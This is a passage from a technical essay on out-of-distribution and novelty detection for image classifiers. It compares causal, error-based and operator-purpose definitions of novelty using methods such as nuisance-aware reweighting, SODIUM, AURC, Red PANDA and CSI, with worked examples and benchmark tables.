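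They give separate explanations for the two kinds of detector. A detector that uses the classifier's outputs fails if those outputs depend mainly on the background. A detector that uses internal features can fail even without a spurious correlation, because the features also record the background. If a boat and a duck share most of their features because both have water behind them, the detector has to model the few remaining features very accurately to tell the two apart. This would explain why so many empty scenes passed even when the background did not predict the class.

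Zhang and Ranganath's remedy, nuisance-aware detection, retrains the classifier and leaves the novelty score as it was. Its first step is to give each training image the weight

p(y) / p(y | c)

Suppose there are 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, and 90% of each appear on their usual background. Of the 50 images with water, 45 show waterbirds, so p(waterbird | water) is 0.9 and each of those 45 images gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each of the five waterbirds on land gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each of the four combinations of bird and background then counts as 25 images, and the background no longer predicts the bird. As with Shimodaira's weights, this requires some examples of each combination.

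For detectors that use features, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty:

loss = reweighted classification loss + λ · I(c; r(x), y)

Here r(x) stands for the classifier's features, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the mutual information, which is zero when the background is independent of the features and the label taken together. A second network estimates I by predicting the background from the features and the label. The penalty has to use the reweighted data because the background predicts the bird in the original data, so removing all information about the background would also remove much of the information about the bird.

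Making the features independent of the background alone is not enough. Suppose content and circumstance are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network's only feature is their sum, minus 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1. This feature is independent of the circumstance. But if novel inputs have contents between −1 and 0, half of them get a feature value between 0 and 1, the same range as the training data. Including the label in the penalty rules this feature out, because the feature and the content together determine the circumstance.

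On Waterbirds, with 70% of the birds on their usual background, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC for detecting scenes without birds from 82.1 to 86.9. Ming and colleagues tried five methods designed to make classifiers work in new settings and obtained AUROCs between 81.1 and 82.9, compared with 81.0 for ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath think those methods failed partly because of how Ming and colleagues divided the data. One environment contained all the water images and the other all the land images, so predicting well in one did not constrain the classifier's behaviour in the other.

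The retraining also has to suit the detector. With 90% of the birds on their usual background, reweighting raised MSP's AUROC on house numbers from 91.5 to 96.3. Adding the penalty lowered it to 69.8, although the feature-based detector had a perfect score with the same network. The penalty can also reduce accuracy. With 70% of the birds on their usual background, accuracy averaged over the bird classes was 93.1% with ordinary training, 92.9% with reweighting and 88.8% with both steps.

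The penalty also did not make the features fully invariant. A separate classifier could still identify the background from them with an AUROC of 0.74, down from 0.92. Zhang and Ranganath also found that the random seed used to generate Waterbirds drastically changed the baseline results, though their methods still helped with three other seeds. Small differences between papers that each generated their own copy of the dataset therefore mean little.

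### New classes in an unfamiliar style

Waterbirds has only two kinds of background, and both occur in training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues set a harder task in which the test images come from a style absent from training. They used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses. They trained on three styles, left one class out, and tested on the fourth style. If the held-out class was houses and the fourth style was sketches, the detector had to accept a sketch of a dog and flag a sketch of a house.

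Their method, SODIUM, first trains a network that splits each image into a semantic part and a variation part and can recombine them. It then replaces each training image's variation part with a random one and penalises the classifier if its features change. It also mixes the semantic parts of images from two classes to make artificial outliers, and trains the classifier to give them different energy scores from real training images. The table gives AUROCs on PACS. IRM (invariant risk minimisation), which trains a classifier to rely on relations that hold in every environment, had the best average of the four rival methods. DDU estimates density in the classifier's features, and the one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training data.

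| Detector | Ordinary training | IRM | SODIUM without outliers | SODIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.0 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| Energy | 80.1 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| DDU | 55.6 | 50.5 | 73.0 | 85.7 |
| One-class SVM | 49.5 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Average | 65.8 | 66.5 | 74.6 | 79.3 |

Making the features insensitive to style accounts for most of the average improvement, but only the two weaker detectors show this pattern. For MSP and the energy score, it added less than a point, while the artificial outliers added six or seven. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that training on outliers improved the detection of new classes but made a classifier less accurate under covariate shift. SODIUM did not have this problem on PACS, where its accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

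Later work has extended the task. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) deals with conditions that change over time and gives the example of a self-driving car that should recognise other cars in fog but flag a bear. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives known and new classes the same distribution of styles, so that a detector cannot succeed by reacting to style.

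In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) removed the need for nuisance labels. Their method, SPROD, computes the average features of each class and assigns every training image to the nearest average. Dogs assigned to the wolf average get an average of their own, on the assumption that they share a circumstance with the wolves, such as snow. SPROD then reassigns the images within each class, recomputes the averages, and scores a new image by its distance from the nearest average. Zohrabi and colleagues report an average AUROC 4.7% better than the second-best detector's across several datasets with spurious correlations.

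SPROD defines core features as those causally related to the label, but it never tests for causes. A husky may be grouped with the wolves because of the snow or because of its face, and the method gives it a separate average in either case. The method is therefore good evidence that unusual members of a class need better representation, but it cannot identify which features are nuisances.

The problem persists in large pretrained models. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that the background affected all the multimodal language models it examined on Waterbirds, though the artificial look of the pasted images may have caused some of the errors.

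### Which environments count as the same task?

Applying the causal view requires finding out which features belong to c. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this. Liu and colleagues proved that labelled data from a single environment are enough to identify s, but only under certain conditions. Most other methods need labels for the nuisance or data from several environments.

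Nuisance labels can be rough. Zhang and Ranganath got similar results on Waterbirds when they used the outer border of each image instead of a background label. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a method that learns to separate birds from backgrounds using 287 hand-drawn masks. But whoever extracts the border or draws the masks has already decided that the background is the nuisance.

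Testing whether a feature predicts the label equally well in several environments seems more objective, since a cause of the label should pass, but a nuisance can pass too. Suppose waterbirds at one lake appear among reeds and landbirds do not, while waves are equally common behind both. At a second lake, the roles of reeds and waves are swapped. Neither feature predicts the bird equally well at both lakes, but their sum can. Ming and colleagues prove more generally that if there are no more environments than background features, and the environments differ enough from one another, some combination of background features predicts the label in the same way in all of them. A third environment, such as an aviary with neither reeds nor waves, would expose the sum of reeds and waves as a nuisance.

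Someone also has to decide which environments to include. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that their environments differ only by covariate shift. That is reasonable if a sketch of a dog should count as a dog, but an archivist who needs to separate drawings from photographs would not treat the four styles of PACS as four versions of one task. Zhang and Ranganath call the relation between background and bird spurious "because it changes across relevant distributions", but the data do not determine which distributions are relevant. In *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, images with a changed style count as OOD in one test and as ID in another.

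### Objects and scenes

The model also needs a target y, which determines what counts as content, as in Ahmed and Courville's example of a bed in a kitchen. The backgrounds in Waterbirds come from Places, a dataset built for recognising scenes, so water is a nuisance in Waterbirds but content in Places. The same would be true if two classifiers trained on the same Waterbirds images, one with labels for the bird and the other with labels for the scene, because the background would be a nuisance only for the first.

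| New image | Target: kind of bird | Target: kind of scene |
|---|---|---|
| Duck in a kitchen | Only the circumstance is new: accept | The content is new: flag |
| Boat on a lake | The content is new: flag | Only the circumstance is new: accept |
| Cat in a kitchen | The content is new: flag | The content is new: flag |

Both columns follow from the same causal definition, and nothing in the images favours one over the other. However, what is content for one target is not always circumstance for the other. As Liu and colleagues point out, moving a desk into a bedroom does not turn the desk into a bed. But replacing the bed with a desk, shelves and a lamp turns the bedroom into an office. The furniture is therefore content for both targets, and wall colour is a nuisance for both.

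A defender of the view can accept all this and reply that, once y is fixed, the rest is a matter of fact. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) takes this approach, defining the visual cause and the spurious correlate relative to a target T. If T is the kind of bird, replacing the lake with a field does not change T, whatever anyone prefers. This is a good reply because it gives people who agree on the target a way to settle their disagreements, by changing one factor and checking whether the correct label changes.

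The check is only as reliable as the label, though. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* keeps an image's old label when it adds a new background, so the procedure assumes that the background is a nuisance and cannot test whether it is. Asking people to label the new images would test this, but their answers may depend on the background. Someone who sees a blurred bird on a lake may write "waterbird" because of the lake. In that case, the background is a cause of y if y is the label people write down, but not if y is the label they ought to write down, which the dataset may not contain.

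Novelty detection adds a difficulty that classification does not have. Suppose y can only be "dog" or "cat". A bushier tail would not turn a dog into a cat or a cat into a dog, so on this definition the tail is a nuisance. But a bushy tail helps distinguish a fox from a dog, and a detector invariant to tails would be less likely to detect the fox. To count the tail as content, the engineer has to give y a third value, "neither", and decide which animals it covers without any examples of it in the training photographs.

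## The view that the model's errors decide

Another view is that a detector should flag an input if and only if the deployed model gets it wrong, regardless of the input's shapes, background or lighting. For example, it should flag a photograph of a dog at night only if the classifier answers something other than "dog". Researchers call this task failure detection.

### Why errors might be the right target

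Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, start from the reason people install detectors. Someone who adds one to a self-driving car or a surgical robot wants to stop wrong predictions before they cause harm. OOD detection is a stand-in for that aim, and it rests on the belief that a network can handle whatever resembles its training data and nothing else. Guérin and colleagues replace it with the scope of the model, the set of inputs that the model f gets right:

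D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for the input x. The ideal detector accepts everything in D_f and flags everything else. Another network trained on the same data will probably have a different scope, and so a different ideal detector.

This definition doesn't require a boundary between ID and OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10's test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the images became OOD, but the labels are enough to check which ones the network got wrong.

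Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* that researchers propose OOD detectors to catch a classifier's mistakes but then test whether the detectors can recognise images from another source. They limit the complaint to cases where a classifier has a defined task. The view therefore does not apply to a factory inspector who looks for odd surfaces without classifying anything, because she has no classification errors to detect.

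### Two models and ten photographs

Suppose classifiers A and B learned to distinguish dogs from cats using the same daylight photographs, but B started from a network already trained on a much wider range of images. Both now label the same ten photographs.

| Photographs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs and a cat in daylight | All correct: accept | All correct: accept |
| A curled-up cat in daylight | "Dog": flag | "Cat": accept |
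| A dog under a street lamp at night | "Dog": accept | "Dog": accept |
| Two dogs in the dark | "Cat" twice: flag both | "Dog" twice: accept both |
| A white cat in the dark | "Cat": accept | "Dog": flag |
| Two foxes in daylight | "Dog" twice: flag both | "Dog" and "cat": flag both |

The ideal detector flags five photographs for model A and three for model B, and its decisions for the two models differ on four of the ten photographs. A detector based on the training labels would flag only the two foxes, whichever model was in use. One based on the data distribution would flag the foxes and all four night photographs.

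Guérin and colleagues describe such mismatches with recall and precision. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, and low recall makes the system less safe. Precision is the share of alarms that point to real errors. When it is low, the system is less available, because every needless alarm withholds a correct answer. Flagging the foxes and the night photographs would catch four of A's five errors, with two needless alarms, and all three of B's errors, with three needless alarms.

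To measure this on real images, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every OOD image and no ID image. They tested it with two networks on 27 OOD sets, which contained new classes, altered images of known classes, or adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a network). In most tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors (median recall was below 0.93). Recall was even lower on the other sets.

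These figures depend on how common novelty is in the test. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of familiar images, and every prediction on a novel image counts as an error. In a test with 5,000 familiar and 5,000 novel images, a perfect novelty detector catches 5,000 of the 5,300 errors, or 94%. With 9,900 familiar and 100 novel images, it catches 100 of 694, or 14%. If novelty is rarer in use than in the benchmark, the benchmark therefore understates the share of errors that a novelty detector misses.

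The view also implies that a training image can be outside the model's scope, if the model misclassifies it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Detectors usually learn what is normal from all the training data, but Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting a simple detector. Its mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision fell very slightly.

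### Sorting inputs by source and correctness

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same rule to the dispute about the night dog. Some researchers want a detector to accept all covariate-shifted images of known classes, which would be right if the classifier never misclassified them. Others want it to reject them all, which would be right if the classifier always did. Real classifiers get some of these images right and others wrong, so Averly and Chao divide the test images by source and by whether the classifier is correct.

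| Source | Classifier correct | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, familiar conditions | Accept | Flag |
| Known class, shifted conditions | Accept | Flag |
| New class | Cannot happen | Flag |

They compared six ImageNet-1K classifiers: ResNets of three depths, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, a vision transformer, and a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50. They later added larger versions of CLIP. They used four image sets for the shifted conditions. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process about a decade later, ImageNet-S consists of sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three classifiers.

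| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet-S | 24.1 | 35.5 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 60.6 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 22.8 | 70.7 |

An ideal detector would flag every ImageNet-A image for the ResNet-50 but only about three in ten for the largest CLIP model. The ResNet-50's accuracy is zero because of how the set was made, but the other rows also differ a good deal between models.

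If the goal is to reject every shifted image, a better classifier can look worse. With a threshold that passed 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R images for the ResNet-50 and 92.3% for the CLIP model of similar size. The CLIP model does worse by that standard, although it classified far more of the images correctly.

Averly and Chao tested five post-hoc detectors: MSP, the energy score, GradNorm, the maximum logit (the highest class score before softmax) and ViM, which combines the logits with information from the features. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the ID images that the model classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector wrongly accepted for the ResNet-50, so lower is better. The last column shows the average over eight sets of new classes.

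| Detector | Misread ID images | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7 | 48.6 |
| Maximum logit | 70.7 | 46.2 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 48.6 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| GradNorm | 89.6 | 46.2 |

GradNorm ties for the best result on new classes but has the worst result on familiar images that the model misclassifies. MSP is the best of the five at detecting these misclassified images, though it still misses most of them. It is also generally the best at separating correct from incorrect answers under shifted conditions.

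The choice of threshold also matters. Researchers usually set it to accept 95% of all ID images, including those the model misclassifies. Misclassified images tend to have a low MSP, so the threshold has to be low, and MSP accepted 66.1% of the new-class images on average. When the detector no longer had to accept misclassified images, that figure fell to 48.6%, while GradNorm's fell only from 49.0% to 46.2%. Much of MSP's poor performance on new classes therefore came from requiring it to accept misclassified images.

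Averly and Chao also report that detectors do better on shifted images when the classifier is more accurate on them, and conclude that making classifiers more robust helps with both problems. They measure detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in picking out correctly classified images. But F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts every image, so at least part of the trend comes from the measure itself. On ImageNet-R, accepting every image would give 53.2 for the ResNet-50 and 75.5 for the CLIP model of similar size. MSP scored 69.8 and 80.3, so it added less for the more accurate classifier.

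### The softmax baseline in a wider test

Defining novelty by the model's errors makes detectors harder to compare. Some methods change how the classifier learns, which changes its errors and therefore the images that the detector should flag. A method could get a higher AUROC by making the classifier worse, if it adds many errors that are easy to spot.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), a measure that falls both when the model makes fewer errors and when its confidence ranks the images better. To compute it, the researcher ranks the images by confidence, accepts the top one, then the top two, and so on, and averages the error rates among the accepted images. Suppose four images rank in the order right, right, wrong, right. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. If the wrong one had ranked last, the AURC would be about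 0.06.

AURC reverses the ranking in one published comparison. ConfidNet adds a second network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The rival method averages the softmax over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but training for the rival method made the classifier more accurate, and the rival method had the lower, and so better, AURC on both datasets. Its AURC was 0.52% against 0.53% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% against 7.3% on CIFAR-100.

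Jaeger and colleagues then tested methods from four research communities that had rarely compared their results. They used six ID datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue images. The test images included ordinary ones, ones with 15 kinds of corruption, and ones from new classes. No published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests. Methods from OOD detection led mainly on new classes that were very different from the training classes. The table gives AURCs in per cent for MSP and MDS, both with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

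| Test images | MSP | MDS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Unseen members of known groups | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |

For the third row, the classifier learned CIFAR-100's superclasses with one class missing from each, so it could still assign images of the missing classes to the right superclass. MDS had more than twice MSP's AURC there, probably because images of an unfamiliar class lie far from the class averages even when the classifier labels them correctly.

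Other studies support the same conclusion. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure detection in medical image classification*, found no confidence score that consistently outperformed a softmax baseline. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did less well at detecting failures. But doing well in these comparisons does not make MSP adequate. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) warns that a model trained on clear daytime images might make errors on night scenes while its softmax scores stay as high as usual, and looks for signs of error in the network's inner layers instead.

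### Who decides what counts as an error?

The rule still needs somebody to say what the correct answer is, and that depends on the class list. Suppose the engineer renames the two outputs "canine" and "feline". Model A's weights and its responses to the ten photographs stay the same, but both of its answers about the foxes become correct because a fox is a canine. The ideal detector for A now flags three photographs instead of five.

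Those who hold this view accept this. Averly and Chao count new classes as errors by definition, and so do Guérin and colleagues, whose perfect novelty detector therefore had a precision of exactly 1 on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues treat new classes as a separate test, and remove familiar images that the model misclassified because including them would dilute the focus on new classes. They therefore still distinguish semantic from covariate shift when they report results, although the rule itself does not mention the distinction.

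The correct label can be unclear for known classes too. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog" after it has been brightened almost beyond recognition. They raise this as an objection to OOD detection, but it applies equally to their own definition. If Ω(x) has no clear value for such an image, there is no fact about whether the classifier got it right. In their example the image keeps its original label, so a prediction of "plane" counts as an error.

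### Right by luck, or for a bad reason

Taken literally, the rule is also impossible to satisfy. Suppose a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat are both completely black, and the classifier labels both "dog". The detector should accept the first and flag the second, but the two images are identical. More generally, if every input is a dog or a cat, a perfect error detector would give the engineer a perfect classifier, since the engineer could switch the label whenever the detector flagged an input. Real detectors can only estimate how likely an error is, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

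A correct answer can also rest on a feature that will soon stop working. A bird classifier that relies on water gets a duck on a lake right, so the rule requires no alarm. If the ducks move to a field, the errors begin without warning. Similarly, the images from the failing sensor that Viviers and colleagues had in mind become noisier for some time before the classifier makes its first mistake. Under this rule, every alarm in that period is false, even though an engineer would want those alarms in order to replace the sensor in time.

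A defender could reply that the detector is meant to assess the present image, and that maintenance is a separate task. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that would suit maintenance better, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a chosen limit. Applied to successive batches, this definition would reveal a gradual decline, but only after accuracy has fallen, and it requires labels for recent images.

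### What an alarm is for

The main advantage of this view is that an alarm has an obvious use. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that hospital staff can refer images that a classifier probably misread to a human expert. People who disagree about whether a night dog is novel can still agree on whether the classifier called it a dog. The ideal detector also raises fewer alarms as the classifier improves, whereas a detector of improbable inputs need not change.

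But the rule ties alarms to wrong answers, whether or not those answers have bad consequences. It counts all errors equally unless someone gives them different weights. Guérin and colleagues partly address this by reporting safety and availability separately, and Jaeger and colleagues by letting users focus on the range of thresholds relevant to their application. Neither step distinguishes one wrong answer from another. If model A controls a door that opens for both dogs and cats, mistaking the curled-up cat for a dog has no effect, but mistaking a fox for a dog lets the fox into the house.

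## The view that the operator's purposes decide

The owner of the dog door minds the fox more than the misread cat because of what the door is for. On the fifth view, such purposes alone decide which differences matter. A difference matters if the person who relies on the detector wants an alarm about it, and otherwise it is a nuisance.

### Two operators and one bus driver

Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, argue for this view with an example about traffic cameras. An operator wants to detect traffic violations and has only recordings of lawful driving to train on. In the recordings, all the taxi drivers happen to be women and all the bus drivers are men. When a woman lawfully drives a bus, a standard detector will probably flag her, because that combination never occurred in training. The alarm is false for this operator, and a system that keeps raising it discriminates against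 women who drive buses.

Suppose a sociologist uses the same recordings to study who becomes a bus driver. She wants the detector to flag the woman at the wheel, and has no interest in a bus that runs a red light. The other criteria don't explain why the two operators want different alarms. All the training recordings have the same label, "normal", so there is no list of classes to consult. The distribution is the same for both operators, and neither has a classifier whose errors the detector could catch. The causal view can distinguish the two operators, but only after somebody has said whether the target is the offence or the driver.

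Even a labelled training set may not show which features are semantic and which are nuisances. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) describes two families of distributions in which every input consists of two features. In one family the first feature is semantic and the second is a nuisance, and in the other the roles are swapped. The families share one distribution, so an algorithm trained on it can't determine which feature is semantic. Predicting from the semantic feature would give 90% accuracy on every distribution in the family. But any algorithm trained on the shared distribution does no better than guessing on some distribution in at least one of the families.

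*No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that an operator cannot avoid choosing by keeping every feature, because each added attribute makes anomalies in the others harder to detect. Suppose a detector measures d independent attributes, each with a variance of 1, and adds up the squared distances from their averages. For normal inputs, this total has a standard deviation of √(2d). An input that is three standard deviations from the average in one attribute, and typical in the rest, adds about 9 to the total. That stands out with 2 attributes, where the total's standard deviation is 2, but not with 200, where it is 20. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that, in a simplified Gaussian model, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate falls as 1/√d. The best detector therefore uses the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, and someone has to guess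 in advance which attribute that will be.

### Naming what to ignore

Cohen and colleagues ask the operator to list nuisances instead of relevant attributes. Bad driving includes speeding, failing to yield and parking in a fire lane, and nobody can list all its forms in advance. But the operator can list the driver's gender as a nuisance, for legal or moral reasons or because of what the operator knows about traffic.

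The method needs a nuisance label for every training image, which is often easy to get. If the nuisance is the camera used, the image files probably already include it. In a small trial, CLIP sorted images of shoes into photographs and sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

Red PANDA starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrains it so that its features f(x) record as much as possible about an image x except the nuisance n. Its first tool is a contrastive loss within each nuisance group:

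L_con = log Σ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))), summed over pairs with nᵢ = nⱼ

Here sim is the cosine similarity. Lowering this loss pushes the features of two images apart only if both show women or both show men. Each group tends to spread evenly over the same sphere, and once both have, an image's position no longer reveals its group. An ordinary contrastive loss would also push images of women away from images of men, which would reward the network for encoding gender.

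Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the two distributions isn't quite enough. The network could put women who turn left where it puts men who turn right, and both groups would still cover the sphere evenly. They report that the corresponding images often line up in practice.

The network could also satisfy the contrastive loss while discarding something relevant, such as the traffic light. A reconstruction loss discourages this by requiring a second network, the generator, to rebuild the image from f(x) and n. The generator gets the driver's gender from n, so f(x) doesn't need to contain it, but f(x) does need to contain the road, the vehicle and the light. A further term encourages the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, such as a blurred one and one with stronger colours.

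Like KNN, the finished detector scores a new image by the distance from its features to those of the nearest training image. If the training has worked, the image of the woman on the bus has features close to those of the men on buses, and an image of a bus running a red light does not.

### What the three scores showed

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues needed images that were unusual but harmless. In each of three datasets, they chose some objects as true anomalies and removed certain harmless combinations, which they call pseudo-anomalies, from the training data. In SmallNORB, which shows objects such as animals and trucks from many directions, the nuisance is the camera's horizontal angle, and one ordinary object is missing from training at each angle. In Edges2Shoes, the nuisance is whether the image is a photograph or a sketch. Slippers are the true anomalies, and photographs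 of sandals and sketches of boots are the pseudo-anomalies. In Cars3D, which shows various car models, the nuisance is again the viewing angle.

All three scores are AUROCs. The anomaly score compares true anomalies with all harmless images. The false-alarm score compares pseudo-anomalies with familiar images, so lower is better, and 0.5 means the detector ranks the two alike. The relative score compares true anomalies with pseudo-anomalies, such as the bus that runs a red light with the woman who drives lawfully. The baseline, DN2, also uses nearest neighbours, but on unmodified features from a pretrained network.

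| Dataset | Detector | Anomaly score | False-alarm score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | DN2 | 0.946 | 0.564 | 0.916 |
| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 0.985 | 0.506 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB | DN2 | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.768 |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes | DN2 | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.455 |
| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.719 |

The improvement on SmallNORB is large, but the usual anomaly score understates it. Another detector, MeanShifted, came within 0.005 of Red PANDA's anomaly score, but its relative score was only 0.811. Presumably pseudo-anomalies made up a small share of the harmless test images, so a detector could rank them badly without lowering its average score much.

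On Edges2Shoes, DN2 did worse than chance on the relative score, which means that it usually ranked a harmless combination as more anomalous than a slipper. Red PANDA usually ranked the slipper higher, but its false-alarm score was worse than DN2's. It ranked a harmless combination as more anomalous than a familiar shoe 71% of the time, although it was designed to ignore such combinations. DN2's lower figure is little evidence in its favor, since its anomaly score was no better than chance. Still, Red PANDA would be a poor choice for an operator who wanted to stop this kind of false alarm.

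All three datasets are also tidy collections with known attributes. Cohen and colleagues expect worse results on ordinary photographs, because existing methods for removing a factor work less well on them.

### Choices made by augmentation and pretraining

Operators who never list what to ignore still ignore some things, because the network they use was trained to ignore them. Cohen and colleagues observe that networks trained to classify ImageNet emphasise the main object in the middle of the picture and respond less to everything else. An engineer who downloads one of these networks to look for litter at the edge of a road has made a poor choice of what to ignore, perhaps without realising that they were making one.

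Augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training images, has a similar effect. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained networks on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, such as horses, and tested whether they could detect images from the other nine. With ordinary contrastive learning on cropped and recoloured copies, the average AUROC was 87.9%. For each further alteration they added, they trained one network to treat the altered copy as the same as the original and another to treat it as different.

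| Alteration | Treated as the same | Treated as different |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by quarter turns | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled pieces | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Added noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |

The treatment of rotation alone thus made a difference of almost 18 points. The novel images were ordinary pictures of other classes, so these figures do not measure how well the network detects rotated horses. A network trained to recognize a horse's orientation probably learns more about the shape of horses, which helps it reject deer. But it also learns to treat a horse on its side as novel, whether or not anyone wants it flagged. A farmer who counts horses from a drone sees them at every angle and would consider rotation a nuisance.

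The best setting also depends on the images. On a collection of textures, which look much the same after a quarter turn, treating rotated copies as different worsened detection, while using noise instead improved it. Tack and colleagues recommend choosing the alteration that an ordinary contrastive detector most easily distinguishes from the originals. For CIFAR-10 this was rotation, with an AUROC of 85.2%. This test identifies changes that are conspicuous in the data, but the operator may still want to ignore them.

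Leaving an alteration out also affects detection. When the researchers stopped training the network to treat cropped copies as the same image, the average AUROC fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, which is close to chance. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), which covers methods that use altered images as artificial anomalies, reports that the settings of the alteration determine whether detection succeeds. Engineers usually have no labelled anomalies to help them choose those settings, so they have to guess what real anomalies will look like.

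### Nuisance novelty

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, build the operator's task into the definition of novelty. They distinguish the world, the observations that sensors make of it, and the internal state of the agent, which is any system that acts on the observations. A state of the world w′ is a world novelty if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taken over all w in E

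Here E is the record of every state the agent has encountered. D_w measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and δ_w is a threshold that depends on what the user needs. Two distinct states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference between them doesn't matter for the task. An observation novelty satisfies the same formula, but with dissimilarity measured on the sensors' output. An agent novelty is an input that the agent treats as new.

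Boult and colleagues also define regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. World regret compares the agent's action with the best action given all the facts, and observation regret compares it with the best action given only the sensor data. A managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret. A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret "significantly disagree".

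The dog door can illustrate this, if the company counts night as sufficiently different from day.

| Animal at the door | What the door does | Observation regret | World regret | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night dog, clearly visible | Opens | None | None | Managed |
| Night dog, too dark to make out | Stays shut | None | High | Nuisance |
| Fox, clearly visible | Opens | High | High | Neither |

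In the second row, keeping the door shut was the best decision possible from a black image, but the dog is still outside. This is a "nuisance novelty" by the formal definition, though nobody would want to ignore it. Only the managed kind of novelty, in the first row, can safely be ignored.

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework to videos and uses "nuisance novelty" in a sense closer to "nuisance variable". The term here means something new that is irrelevant to the task and that the classifier should tolerate. A classifier might report a new activity when a dancer wears a shirt in a colour absent from training, but the activity is still dancing. If someone knocks a camera over, the picture rotates but the activities in it stay the same. A technician who maintains the cameras would want to know about the second case.

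Boult and colleagues tested their definitions on CartPole, a simulated problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and speed of the pole, but not gravity or the strength of its own push. The researchers changed these hidden values without changing the agent's assumptions. The agent's predictions became less accurate when its push changed, so the change counted as a novelty. The researchers were surprised that moderate changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of the push didn't affect how well the agent balanced the pole, although a steady sideways force on the cart did.

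CartPole suggests a more careful version of the view, in which the operator's purpose determines what counts as a loss, here a fallen pole or a cart that leaves its track. The operator can still be wrong about which changes cause that loss, because that is a matter of fact. Boult and colleagues themselves warn against defining in advance what matters to a task. They also note that nobody can assign regret to an unknown item until after the event, so their definitions are better suited to evaluating a detector than to building one.

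### Stating the purpose in words

Red PANDA requires a nuisance label for every training image. Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, let the operator describe an attribute in words instead. To specify hair colour, for example, she writes phrases such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and the same for other colours. CLIP converts the phrases into vectors, and the method subtracts these from one another and extracts the main directions in which they differ, c₁ to c_d. If these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the operator can apply either of two transformations to an image's features v:

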